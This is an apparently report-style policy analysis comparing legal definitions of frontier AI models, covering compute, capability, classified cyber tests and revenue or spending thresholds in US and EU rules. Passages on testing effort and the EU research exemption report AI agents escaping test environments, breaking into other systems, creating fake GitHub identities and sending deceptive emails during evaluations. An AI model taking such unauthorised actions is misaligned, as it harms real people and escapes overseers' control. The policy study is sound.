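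Opponents argued that the bill would stifle innovation, and the state assembly amended it repeatedly. The final text dropped the clause on equivalent performance. To be covered, a model now had to exceed 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million to train at average cloud prices. For fine-tuned versions of covered models, the thresholds were at least 3 × 10^25 operations and more than $10 million. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024.

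Changing "or" to "and" reversed the effect of the extra condition. The three hypothetical models below are all as capable as a 2024 model trained with 10^26 operations.

| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Training cost | May 2024 text | Final text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large and expensive | 2 × 10^26 | $280 million | Covered | Covered |
| Large, on cheaper chips | 1.2 × 10^26 | $60 million | Covered | Not covered |
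| Small and efficient | 2 × 10^25 | $28 million | Covered | Not covered |

The $100 million cost floor made little difference in 2024, when 10^26 operations cost more than that anyway (about $140 million at the illustrative $2 per chip-hour). If the price of computing fell by half, a developer could perform 1.4 × 10^26 operations before reaching the floor, and if it fell to a tenth, 7 × 10^26. As prices fell, the final text would therefore have exempted models trained with more and more compute. A state agency could have changed the compute threshold from 2027, but changing the cost floor would have required a new statute.

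The May text compared models with one trained on 10^26 FLOP in 2024. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* notes that this model was hypothetical, since the most capable models of the time had used 5 × 10^25 FLOP or less. Developers would have had to estimate its benchmark scores from scaling trends. Scores on common benchmarks also reach their ceilings within a few years, after which many models look "similar". And because the clause depended on the performance expected from a given quantity of training compute, it might have missed distilled models, which get most of their ability from a teacher model and little from their own training run.

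Still, the May version was better suited to a law about severe risks. The small, efficient model in the table is as capable as the large ones, and excluding it from the law leaves the public protected only if small developers' models are less dangerous. The best defence of the final version is practical, since a company can read its compute and costs from its own records but could argue for a long time about whether its model performs similarly to others.

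### The classified test of June 2026

Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, defines a "covered frontier model" solely by its advanced cyber capabilities. It gave several agencies 60 days to build a "classified benchmarking process" for those capabilities and to set the threshold at which a model is covered. The NSA's director makes the determination after consulting the national cyber director, the president's science adviser, the head of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and, where appropriate, defence officials. The order contains no compute figure, public benchmark or description of the level of skill required.

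Participating developers can ask whether a model still under development qualifies. If it does, they can give the government access for up to 30 days before they release it to other "trusted partners", whom they select together with the government. The general public may have to wait longer. Designation can also widen a model's use, because CISA is supposed to make it easier for rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities to use covered models to defend themselves. The order creates no rights enforceable in court, so a developer could not rely on it to challenge a designation.

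The agencies were also to design a voluntary framework for this. An official confirms in Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) that it was complete by the deadline at the start of August. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, and a larger group of companies reviewed the framework at the White House on 4 August. The administration did not publish it.

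Outsiders know about its contents mainly from people briefed on that meeting. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), they said a covered model is closed-source, has state-of-the-art capabilities and poses national security risks, but they found no clear definition of "state-of-the-art" or of a national security risk. If this account is right, the framework is narrower than the order, which makes no exception for open models. A model could exceed the NSA's threshold and still fall outside the framework because its weights are public or because a better model exists. Nolan (2026) points out in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* that the exception for open models would leave out the Chinese releases that worry Washington most.

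The non-profit Protect Democracy has sued to obtain the framework's text (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). The first response was 132 pages long, almost all of it blacked out (Marcus, 2026, *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*). On 30 October the government withheld another 30 records in full. The accompanying index lists a seven-page "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models" dated 31 July (Bot Mutiny, 2026, *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records*). The government cites national security among its grounds for withholding the framework, although a report in August said the document was not classified (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*).

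The index shows that the system is in use. Twenty-eight of the records, dated 25 June to 17 September, are messages telling AI companies which trusted partners had been cleared for early access to a covered model. Officials were therefore clearing partners about three weeks after the order and more than a month before they finished the framework. The index does not name the companies or the models.

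| | Set out in the order | Reported or still secret |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | The NSA's director, after consulting other officials | Officials from several agencies reportedly take part in the review |
| What evaluators test | Advanced cyber capabilities | The tasks and threshold are classified; "state-of-the-art" and "national security risk" reportedly lack clear definitions |
| What follows | Up to 30 days of government access, then early access for trusted partners | Secure storage, access logs and limits on employees' own use, according to Axios; the partners' names are secret |
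| Legal force | Voluntary, with no licence requirement | Disputed |

The dispute over legal force arises from events in June. On 12 June, the Department of Commerce applied export controls that removed Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models from public access. Two weeks later, at the government's request, OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners. The administration cleared a broad launch in July. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that companies can't treat such requests as voluntary after what happened to Anthropic.

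The think tank is a critic of the administration, but the sequence of events supports its point about pressure. The sequence is weaker evidence about the definition, because the June order does not mention export controls and both episodes took place before the framework was finished. The episodes show that a company may face restrictions whether or not it volunteers, but not that designation as a covered model leads to them.

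### A category for models nobody understands yet

Each of these tests requires someone to decide in advance what to measure. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* discusses adding an "epistemic element" to the definition to address dangers that nobody has thought of. A law with this element would separate well-understood models from poorly understood ones, and a model would leave the frontier category once regulators were familiar enough with its capabilities and risks.

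The precedent is an American chemicals law, the Toxic Substances Control Act. Under it, the Environmental Protection Agency keeps a list of substances that companies make or have made in the United States. Any substance missing from the list is legally "new", even if chemists have long known about it, and a company needs clearance before manufacturing it. The list includes dangerous chemicals because listing means only that a substance is familiar, and other rules deal with known hazards.

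A version for AI might begin with a register of models that the regulator considers understood. A developer of any other sufficiently advanced model would have to give researchers access, report incidents and run tests. Once the evidence was good enough, the regulator would add the model to the register and those duties would end. If the model turned out to have a dangerous capability, rules for that danger would apply instead.

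An unfamiliarity test fits the original reason for regulating the frontier better than a rank test does. Under a rank test, the duties attached to a model end when a rival overtakes it, whether or not anyone has studied it. Some definitions include a 12-month lag, on the assumption that a year of use brings enough understanding. An unfamiliarity test would involve checking whether it has. Developers would also have a reason to let outsiders study their models, since that would be the quickest way out of the category.

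The comparison with chemicals is limited because a chemical has a fixed structure, while developers fine-tune models, connect them to new tools and run them in teams. Anthropic's agents found far more security flaws when they coordinated than when they worked separately, so a regulator that understood only the single agent would not have understood what the team could do. The law would have to specify which changes put a model back in the category, and a strict rule could put it back every few weeks.

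The test also needs a way to exclude the many new models that are unfamiliar only because nobody has a reason to study them. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* concludes that a law would probably have to use a proxy for unfamiliarity or let a regulator classify models by a set procedure. The 10^26 threshold of 2023 was partly such a proxy. It was at least twice the compute of the most capable models then in existence, so any model that crossed it would have been unfamiliar. Several models have since crossed it, so crossing it no longer means that a model is unfamiliar.

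### Testing before and after training

Evaluators can't test a model that doesn't exist yet, so a capability definition gives a regulator little control over training. Even a finished model may be hard to assess. According to Recital 111 of the EU's AI Act, people may understand a model's full range of abilities better once it is on the market.

Lawmakers can partly avoid this problem by relying on forecasts. In the EU, the two-week notification period also starts when a provider learns that its model *will* meet the capability condition, and the May 2024 text of SB 1047 depended on what one could reasonably expect. Developers forecast average performance fairly well, but specific skills are harder to predict, and the cyber results of early 2026 exceeded even a recently revised trend. A rule based on forecasts would therefore work better for general ability than for a particular danger.

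Developers can also test a model at intervals during training. The American framework seems to make little use of such tests, since officials reportedly asked for models as close to public release as possible. Testing a nearly finished model best shows what users will get, but by then the developer's own staff and agents may have been using it for months. This is a serious gap if the danger begins inside the company. The reported limits on employees' access would apply only during the review.

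Late measurement matters much less for rules about release, because a regulator can require tests after training and before launch, and 30 days is enough time to run many of them. Rules about training itself need an earlier trigger, most obviously compute.

### How hard the testers try

A test result also depends on how many attempts the evaluator runs. Suppose a law covers any model that completes a simulated network attack at least once, and a model succeeds in 5 per cent of attempts. It has a 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40 per cent, chance of meeting the definition in ten attempts, and a 92 per cent chance in fifty. A law that instead required success in more than half of ten attempts would have excluded Mythos Preview in April 2026, when it finished AISI's main simulation three times, but covered the newer version tested a month later, which finished it six times.

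Using more computing in a test can also change the result. Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached AISI's limit of 100 million tokens, so a smaller budget would have made it look weaker. A company that tests its own model and hopes to avoid being covered by the law has a reason to stop the test early.

A regulator can reduce this problem by specifying the testing effort in the definition. It could set the number of attempts, the tools, the token budget and the hours of expert help at roughly what a capable attacker could afford. It could also require outsiders to do the testing, on a version of the model without safeguards, in line with the 2023 order. The result would still be only a lower limit on the model's ability, and the regulator would have to raise the budget as computing became cheaper. But two laboratories that followed the same procedure should usually reach the same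 classification.

More thorough tests can do harm. Nolan reports that in July 2026 AISI recorded 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations during its cyber evaluations, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. The models created fake identities on the code-sharing site GitHub and sent deceptive emails. AISI had deliberately given them internet access and switched off important safety filters, as a serious attempt to find their limits requires. It has since been building stricter network controls and live monitoring. If a law requires maximum effort from evaluators, it should also require that the tests take place in secure environments.

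### General scores and particular dangers

The European definition and the May 2024 text of SB 1047 both measure general ability, which is an imperfect guide to danger. In XBOW's tests, some cheap models that ranked modestly on general ability were good at hacking. A model could also excel at law, translation and mathematics without much increasing anyone's ability to cause a disaster.

Defenders of general tests usually argue that nobody can list every danger in advance. It makes sense to look for new dangers in a model that is better than its predecessors at nearly everything. That justifies duties to investigate, but it is a weak basis for restricting a model after a thorough investigation has found nothing wrong. The European rebuttal procedure could exempt such models from restrictions, provided the Commission accepts arguments about risk as well as capability.

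A definition could instead refer directly to risk, so that it excludes capable models that are demonstrably safe. Risk is even harder to measure, because it depends on more than the model. A model that finds software flaws poses less risk if only hospital security teams can use it than if anyone can download it. Anyone applying such a definition would have to assess the users and the defences as well as the model, and the result could change overnight if the developer published the weights.

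The June order avoids much of this difficulty by testing one dangerous skill. But a model of average hacking ability that could help design a novel biological weapon would not be a covered frontier model under the cyber threshold. The 2023 order was broader, since its three dangers were only examples. A lawmaker could combine the approaches by setting a separate test for each known danger, any one of which would be enough for a model to be covered, and adding a general test for models that might bring unknown dangers. This would cost more and cover more models, but it seems unwise to save money by not testing for biological weapons.

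### Planning for a secret test

Developers cannot prepare for the American threshold because they are not allowed to see it. The law firm Ropes & Gray warns that companies may not know in advance whether their models meet the standard, and that the public will not get the chance to comment that it usually has on federal standards. Official statements about the programme's reach also differ. The White House insisted, in PBS's *Trump signs executive order*, that it was not overseeing all new models. In August, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that the NSA wanted access to all of them.

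The government has good reasons to keep the test tasks secret. Published tasks end up in training data, and a developer could train a model to fail them. A precise account of which hacking skills concern the NSA would also interest attackers. Developers can ask the government about a particular model, and because the programme is voluntary, they don't break the law if they guess wrongly whether a model is covered.

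These reasons do not extend to the rest of the framework. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* suggests keeping the benchmarks classified while using a public compute or capability screen to show developers whether to expect a review. Such a screen would sometimes be wrong, but it would let a company plan its release date and budget. The option to ask the NSA is less useful for planning, because the answer may come after the company has spent most of the money on training. Ropes & Gray adds that foreign developers may be reluctant to hand a model to an American intelligence agency.

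Secrecy also makes mistakes harder to find. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside check. It proposes that federally funded research centres, which already have secure facilities and do not depend on AI companies for money, assess the evaluation standards, and that NIST publish criteria for trusted partners. Neither change would declassify the classified tasks. More than two dozen organisations from the left and right have asked for the framework itself, according to Semafor.

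Other parts of the government may also be publishing less evidence. A June letter from Senator Budd's office, *CAISI Letter* (2026), concerns reports that the civilian testing centre at NIST was told to stop publishing its findings on frontier models. If those reports are accurate, outsiders have lost one of the few sets of official results they could have compared with the NSA's decisions.

The European capability test is public but not much easier to plan for, because the Act sets no score for developers to stay below. European developers can plan mainly because the compute presumption gives them a threshold in advance. The United States could publish a similar threshold without revealing any classified tasks.

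## Definitions by the size of the developer

Several laws and proposals use revenue or spending to decide which companies have to comply, because a developer knows what it earned last year and roughly what it will spend this year, but not how its next model will score on a classified test. Most of them combine a revenue or spending threshold with a compute threshold, mainly to spare small firms. A more radical proposal, known as entity-based regulation, would leave the model out of the definition and regulate the company.

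### The argument for regulating companies

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, makes a detailed case for this approach. It begins with how quickly a legal description of a model goes out of date. California's SB 1047 used training compute to identify the generation of models after GPT-4. In the month the governor vetoed the bill, OpenAI introduced o1-mini, a small reasoning model that beat many frontier models at mathematics and programming but would almost certainly have fallen below the bill's compute threshold.

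Ball and Ramakrishnan also expect training compute to become harder to define. If a training run crashes and engineers restart it from a saved copy, the law has to specify whether the lost compute counts. If a model keeps learning after release, all the compute its customers use might count as training. And if a regulated model discovers a design that lets its successor train with far less compute, somebody has to decide whether the successor is regulated too. Each question has several reasonable answers, so two states with nearly identical laws could classify the same model differently.

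If a law instead defined the models it covers by dangerous properties, such as a strong tendency to deceive, developers would have a reason not to look for those properties. The paper argues that a large part of frontier regulation's purpose is to find out about them.

Ball and Ramakrishnan also describe risks that do not come from any single model. A company may guard a valuable algorithm so badly that a foreign government steals it, or fail to vet an employee who then sabotages its safety systems. It may use an unreleased model to trade on financial markets, where the danger depends partly on the staff and software around the model. A company could also have two models, a very capable agent with no secret knowledge of biological weapons and a much weaker model that has such knowledge. The two could be dangerous together even if neither is especially dangerous alone.

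They compare AI developers with banks. American law regulates drugs one product at a time because a drug rarely becomes more dangerous after it leaves the factory, but regulators supervise the bank itself because bad management can make a sound financial product risky overnight. AI services are more like the bank's products, because developers keep running and changing them. The comparison suits chatbots and agents on a developer's own servers. It works less well for open-weight models, because the developer can't change copies that people have already downloaded.

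The paper's sample statute would cover anyone who spent more than $1 billion on research and development of general-purpose AI models in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. The figure is illustrative, and the paper mentions alternatives such as spending on compute alone. Ball and Ramakrishnan estimated that five to ten American firms were producing frontier systems at the time.

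This trigger removes the need to decide what counts as a new model, which is useful because developers can now improve a model greatly without a new pretraining run or a new name. A company could have to report any dangerous capabilities in its models at regular intervals, and also between those reports whenever it made a decision likely to make a model much more capable.

Much of this argument, though, is about what the rules should contain rather than who should follow them. A law could use a compute threshold to identify a company and then regulate its security, staffing and unreleased models. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept this hybrid as a sensible intermediate step. The case for a financial trigger therefore depends mostly on whether spending is a better proxy than compute.

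A spending threshold is probably a good way to identify the leading companies, which change more slowly than their models do. It is less good at marking a fixed level of danger. Research budgets at leading companies such as OpenAI have grown quickly, so a fixed line at $1 billion could soon include companies well behind the leaders, and a given sum buys more capability each year. The law also has to define which spending counts. The sample statute counts work on models with reasoning comparable to "typical human cognition", and a company with teams for robots, search and chatbots could argue at length about which budgets that includes. This will usually make no difference for the leaders, because their spending will be far above the line.

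### Revenue and spending tests in current proposals

California's SB 53 puts some duties, such as reporting serious incidents, on every developer above its compute threshold. According to Longterm Wiki, the strictest requirements apply only to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue. That total includes revenue from any line of business and from affiliates. These large developers must write, publish and follow a safety framework.

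The FRONTIER Act, a House bill from July 2026, would impose three levels of duty on developers, according to a summary from Rep. Trahan's office. Every developer above the compute threshold would have to report critical safety incidents and publish a report when it deploys a new frontier model. A "large" developer would also have to publish a safety framework, undergo an annual independent audit and report catastrophic risks from its models, including risks from internal use. A "very large" developer would have to retain a licensed outside organisation that continuously assesses its handling of risk and can see unredacted records at any time.

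Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (June 2026) proposes a single level. A developer qualifies if it develops models that take more than 10^25 FLOP to train and also has either large AI revenue or a large research budget. A government agency would review these criteria at least once a year. Although the definition starts with models, some of the duties follow Ball and Ramakrishnan's advice to look at the whole company. For example, a developer would report every six months on the risks of all the models it offers to customers, plus any substantially riskier ones it uses internally.

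| Rule or proposal | Financial test | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample statute | Over $1 billion in AI research spending | Previous calendar year, or planned for the current one |
| SB 53, large developer | Over $500 million in revenue | Previous calendar year |
| FRONTIER Act, large developer | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending | Previous 36 months |
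| FRONTIER Act, very large developer | Over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending | Previous 36 months |
| Anthropic's framework | Over $500 million in AI revenue or over $1 billion in AI research spending | One year |

The period over which a test measures spending or revenue matters as much as the amount. A developer that spends $400 million a year reaches $1.2 billion in 36 months, which meets the spending part of the FRONTIER Act's "large" test, but its annual spending is far below the $1 billion threshold in the Carnegie paper and in Anthropic's framework. A test based on the previous year is also slow to cover fast-growing companies. If a company's revenue jumps from $100 million in 2026 to $2 billion in 2027, it does not become a large developer in California until 2028. The Carnegie paper avoids this delay by counting planned spending.

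A company might try to stay below any of these thresholds by dividing its spending among several subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that banking, labour and bankruptcy law already have ways to treat connected companies as one. They also think evasion would be easy to spot among so few firms. SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act deal with the problem by counting a developer and its affiliates together.

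### David Sacks and the Anthropic draft

On 16 October 2026 Politico published a confidential draft of a federal AI safety bill that Anthropic had been showing to lawmakers. Anthropic confirmed that the draft was its own. A spokesperson said that the bill "represents the proposals" in the June framework (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports*, 2026). Anthony Cimino, who leads the company's federal affairs team, called it "a translation of those ideas into legislative language" (quoted in Mowshowitz, *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, 2026).

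The next day David Sacks, a co-chair of President Trump's council of science advisers and formerly the administration's AI adviser, wrote that some of the bill's ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but that as written it "will eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley" (24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026)). On 30 November he argued that the proposed threshold of 10^25 FLOP is about a hundredth of what leading models now take, and that the cost of compliance would give well-funded laboratories an advantage over small ones (EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*).

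Most of what is publicly known about the draft concerns other provisions. Commerce could block a model only by persuading a federal court that the model posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage or killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that escaped its developer's control. The draft would also override some state laws, though Anthropic has promised to rewrite that part, as Stanciuc reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026).

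24/7 Wall St. describes the draft as classifying models above 10^25 FLOP as frontier systems and mentions no financial test. The June framework has one, and both of Anthropic's statements imply that the draft follows the framework, but they do not prove that it copies this clause. The dispute largely depends on whether it does. Dozens of models have already reached 10^25 FLOP, and at $2 per chip-hour such a training run costs about $14 million, which many start-ups could afford. If compute is the only test, Sacks is right that the bill would apply to far more than the leading companies.

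"Most of Silicon Valley" is a considerable exaggeration under the financial test, because very few start-ups earn $500 million from AI or spend $1 billion a year on research. Cesar Fernandez, who handles Anthropic's relations with state governments, told WIRED that "it's hard to imagine a startup meeting" a $500 million revenue threshold. WIRED replied that a handful of promising start-ups arguably could, since a competitive frontier model now takes billions of dollars in capital. But a small-business exemption is hardly meant to protect a start-up with that much money.

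Sacks's point is harder to dismiss because he says "eventually". The framework does not define "AI-derived" revenue, so more of ordinary software companies' sales could count as they build AI into their products. A company with $500 million in such sales would then need only one sizeable model of its own to qualify. Regular reviews could correct this by raising the thresholds. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, criticises the draft as rigid because it never lets Commerce set standards for evaluators or for safe models. If the draft's definition of a developer is equally rigid, Sacks's worry becomes more plausible with time.

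Hashim and other safety advocates attacked the draft for the opposite reason, that it would make dangerous models too hard to stop. Cimino's reply mostly addressed their complaints about state laws, court orders and the size of the harm required.

### Three companies

Suppose three companies have each trained a model with 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP, which is above every compute threshold in these laws and proposals, so only the financial tests separate them. Their annual financial figures have been steady for three years. The first is a small laboratory that sells nothing. The second is an open-weight developer based abroad that gets all its revenue from AI. The third is a very large retailer that earns $100 million a year from AI and whose model is no better than dozens of others.

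| | Laboratory | Open-weight developer | Retailer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annual revenue | None | $300 million | $40 billion |
| Annual AI research spending | $1.5 billion | $600 million | $400 million |
| SB 53, large | No | No | Yes |
| FRONTIER Act, large | No | Yes | Yes |
| Anthropic's framework | Yes | No | No |
| Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample | Yes | No | No |

The laboratory is a plausible example. The venture capitalist Martin Casado argues that 20 people can now put $1 billion to good use, which a start-up of ten could not have done 20 years ago, according to the Chinese news site 华尔街见闻 in *知名风投a16z* (2026). Yet the laboratory, which has by far the largest research budget of the three companies, escapes the stricter duties in both SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act because it has no revenue. Under the FRONTIER Act it would still have to report critical incidents, but if it used its model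 only for its own research, it might never have to publish anything about the model. Commerce could issue an emergency order against the model, but would have little information to base it on.

The revenue condition is flawed because it can exclude a laboratory that spends heavily on unreleased work but earns little. Unreleased work is one of the main reasons to regulate companies, and a laboratory that spends $1.5 billion a year can afford an audit. A law could fix this by covering developers with high spending regardless of their revenue, as Anthropic's framework does.

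The open-weight developer is a harder case because, although it counts as large under the FRONTIER Act, American officials would have trouble checking its spending or auditing it abroad. Its accounts may also understate its resources if a foreign government supplies cheap chips or electricity. American companies can also build on its work. ChinaTechNews.com's *David Sacks Warns Anthropic Doesn't Want Competition* (2026) reports two examples from Sacks, the US start-ups Thinking Machines and Cursor, which further trained the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K2.5 on their own data. A similar start-up might spend too little to qualify under any of these tests, while the original developer remained beyond the reach of American officials.

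Counting users instead of money would not solve this. A draft statute by Ball sets a threshold of 25 million monthly users in the United States, averaged over a year. It counts people who log in to the developer's system or connect to it through software. People who run a downloaded copy on their own computers do neither, so a very popular open-weight model could have almost no users under the draft.

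The retailer shows the opposite error, because its grocery sales make it a large developer in California although its model is unremarkable and its AI budget is the smallest of the three. Compliance would cost such a company little, but the regulator would have to read its safety framework, and few officials have the technical knowledge to do that. Anthropic's narrower measure, AI revenue, avoids this error. The retailer could still qualify later by raising its research budget above $1 billion. Covering it then might be reasonable even if its current model were mediocre, because it could afford to build a much better one.

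### Size and risk

The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group whose members include Google, Amazon and Meta, objects that a developer's size is a poor measure of how dangerous its models are. CCIA's *An Examination of California and New York Policy on Regulating Frontier AI* (2025) argues that small companies can develop "hugely influential and potentially risky models" with abilities similar to those of large developers' models, and that other companies can make a model more dangerous by modifying it. CCIA opposed both states' bills, so it was not asking for heavier duties on small firms. Its members would benefit if lawmakers dropped the size distinction along with the rules.

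The objection is still a good one. Several of the cheap models that XBOW found to be good at hacking came from large companies, but cheap training and distillation are making it easier for small companies to produce similar ones. Ball and Ramakrishnan concede that their approach may be inadequate if dangerous abilities spread to models far behind the frontier. They say they have no very good answer for that situation, but suggest investing heavily in defending critical infrastructure. Even then, they think large developers would need separate rules, because the newest risks would probably appear at those companies first.

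When Anthropic endorsed SB 53 in 2025, it gave two reasons for sparing start-ups: they are less likely to develop powerful models, and they should not bear unnecessary burdens. More efficient training weakens the first reason but not the second. Writing a safety framework, hiring an auditor and answering a regulator cost a similar amount whatever a company earns. If they cost $5 million a year, that is 0.05 per cent of $10 billion in revenue, 1 per cent of $500 million and 25 per cent of $20 million. Equal duties would therefore favour the largest companies, which is also Sacks's complaint about the Anthropic draft.

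High fixed costs are a reason to make compliance cheaper for small firms, but not necessarily to exempt them from every requirement. An incident report costs little, so it is reasonable to require one from a developer with ten employees if its model escapes from a test environment. Expensive evaluations are harder to justify for such a firm unless someone else pays. Anthropic's framework suggests government or pooled industry funding for evaluators, mainly to keep them independent of the companies they assess. That funding could also pay for tests of a small developer's model when there is good reason to think the model is dangerous.

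The FRONTIER Act would leave officials little room to extend the stricter duties in this way. The new under secretary for AI security could raise the compute, revenue and spending thresholds by regulation but not lower them. This would protect growing companies from a sudden expansion of the law. But if a firm with a $30 million budget built a model as dangerous as today's best, Congress would have to pass a new law to classify that firm as a "large" developer.

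## Who is regulated, when, and how definitions are updated

Size tests can miss a small firm with a dangerous model, and other definitions have different gaps. The easiest way to find these gaps is to apply several sets of rules to the same models.

### Five invented models

Suppose a very large American company trains a model with 2 × 10^26 FLOP, then uses that model's answers to train a small one with 5 × 10^24 FLOP. A start-up that earned $20 million last year, its first year of sales, trains a model with 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP. A foreign developer publishes the weights of a model trained with 4 × 10^25 FLOP, and a small laboratory trains a model only on DNA sequences with 5 × 10^23 FLOP. All five models are available in California and the EU. Each column below applies one set of rules alone, because the FRONTIER Act is still a bill and would displace much of California's SB 53.

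| Model | EU AI Act | SB 53 | FRONTIER Act | June 2026 order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Giant's model, 2 × 10^26 | Upper tier: notification, testing, risk reduction, incident reports, security | Safety framework, full transparency report, quarterly summaries on internal use, incident reports | Similar to SB 53, plus registration, yearly audit and a licensed verifier | Unknown (secret cyber test); access is voluntary |
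| Distilled offspring, 5 × 10^24 | Lower tier: documentation, copyright policy, summary of training data; the Commission could move it up | None | None, unless an emergency order against the parent covers it | Unknown |
| Start-up's model, 1.5 × 10^26 | Upper tier, same duties as the giant | Short transparency report, incident reports | Transparency report, incident reports | Unknown |
| Foreign open-weight model, 4 × 10^25 | Upper tier | None | None | Reportedly outside |
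| Biology model, 5 × 10^23 | Probably none | None | None | Almost certainly outside, since the test concerns cyber skills |

The EU's upper tier has no revenue test, so it treats large companies and start-ups alike. It also covers foreign models. Publishing a model's weights can exempt its developer from some lower-tier paperwork, but not from upper-tier duties.

AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the text of the law, requires the start-up's transparency report to give a website, a way to contact the company, the release date, the languages and types of output, the intended uses and any restrictions. None of these items concerns danger, and only large developers must add summaries of their risk assessments. The start-up could therefore release a model nearly as big as the giant's without publishing such a summary. At $2 per chip-hour, its training run would have cost about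 $210 million, which its investors could pay.

The start-up could become a large developer under the FRONTIER Act without changing its model. If it earned $20 million a year for three years, its 36-month revenue would be $60 million, above the bill's $50 million threshold. It would then count as a large developer if it had also spent $1 billion on AI.

The distilled model creates no duties of its own in the United States, though the large developer would still have to assess the risks of using the original model internally. The bill before the U.S. House of Representatives has one provision for such models, which extends an emergency order against a frontier model to any model trained "in substantial part" on its outputs, but only if the developer builds that model after receiving the order. If the developer had finished the distilled model before then, the Secretary of Commerce might have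 no power over it, because an order can name only frontier models.

The last column has the most unknowns. DiMolfetta reported that the NSA's deputy director did not disclose which companies take part, so outsiders can't tell whether anyone has submitted a model like the giant's or whether it passed the threshold.

### Training, internal use and release

When a duty begins can matter as much as what it requires. Suppose the giant's training run starts on 1 March 2027 and adds 2 × 10^24 FLOP a day for 100 days. It passes 10^25 FLOP on 5 March and 10^26 on 19 April, and ends on 8 June. The company's staff and agents then use the model for almost four months before its release on 1 October.

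In the EU, the two-week notification period starts no later than the training run, so the company must notify the Commission by 15 March at the latest. Under the Commission's guidelines, a model's lifecycle begins with its large pretraining run, and the provider is expected to assess and reduce systemic risks from then on.

SB 53 covers a developer from the first day of training, because it includes anyone who has begun a run and "intends to use" enough computing power. The FRONTIER Act leaves out the words about intention. It covers an entity that has "trained, or initiated the training of" a frontier model, and defines a frontier model as one that "was trained" with more than 10^26 operations. This makes no difference to a company that already has such a model. But a large company training its first might become a frontier developer either on 1 March or on 19 April. It would have 90 days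 to publish a safety framework, which would fall due on 30 May, before the run ended, or on 18 July, 40 days after it ended. (This assumes the act had been in force for at least a year.)

From June to October, the giant has its model but nobody outside the company does. SB 53 requires a large developer to send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. The law does not set a standard for the assessment, and the summaries are exempt from public records requests. The FRONTIER Act would keep the quarterly summary and also require licensed outside verifiers to examine internal use at the very largest developers. The start-up would owe nothing at this stage under either law unless something went wrong.

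European law is less clear about these months. The AI Act's preamble exempts a model that its developer uses only for internal processes, provided these are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. The exemption covers a model that writes memos for its developer's accountants, but it may not cover one that helps design the next commercial model, because that work could be essential to a product.

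Both SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act require a developer to publish a transparency report by the time it deploys a model. Sharing a model with outsiders mainly so that they can develop or evaluate it does not count as deployment under either. The FRONTIER Act also lets a developer postpone publication if it deploys the model confidentially for security reasons and sends the report to the Department of Commerce. Banks and utilities could therefore use a model for weeks before the public saw any account of its risks.

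The White House order of June 2026 applies late in the model's timeline. If the giant gave trusted partners access on 1 September, the government's 30 days with the model could start on 2 August, 55 days after the company's own staff and agents began using it.

California may impose duties earlier in a model's development. On 18 November, Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) set out recommendations from the state's Government Operations Agency, which consulted four outside experts. The recommendations include independent testing through all stages of training, development and deployment, a state power to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency, and a power to cap recursive self-improvement. The proposals also include baseline standards for all AI companies. If the legislature applied those standards literally to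 every AI company, California's definition of a frontier developer would determine only which companies have heavier duties.

### The EU's research exemption

OpenAI and Anthropic have both disclosed that AI agents escaped test environments and broke into other systems. By mid-October 2026, the European Commission had reportedly asked both companies how they contain and test their models, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026). The same article says some lawyers argued that the AI Act's research exemption covers such testing. On 4 December, Reuters cited a Bloomberg report that the Commission planned to open formal investigations as soon as that month.

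The dispute is over Article 2 of the Act, which excludes research, testing and development "prior to" a model being placed on the market or put into service. The exclusion does not cover testing in real-world conditions.

The companies can argue that these were laboratory tests of unfinished products and that, although containment failed, nobody intended to run a test in the real world. The Act's definition of real-world testing supports them, since it describes a planned exercise to gather data on how a system performs its intended purpose, and an accidental break-in fits that description poorly. The Commission can answer that the agents acted on real computers belonging to real people, and that a developer should not escape the law because its safeguards were worse than it thought.

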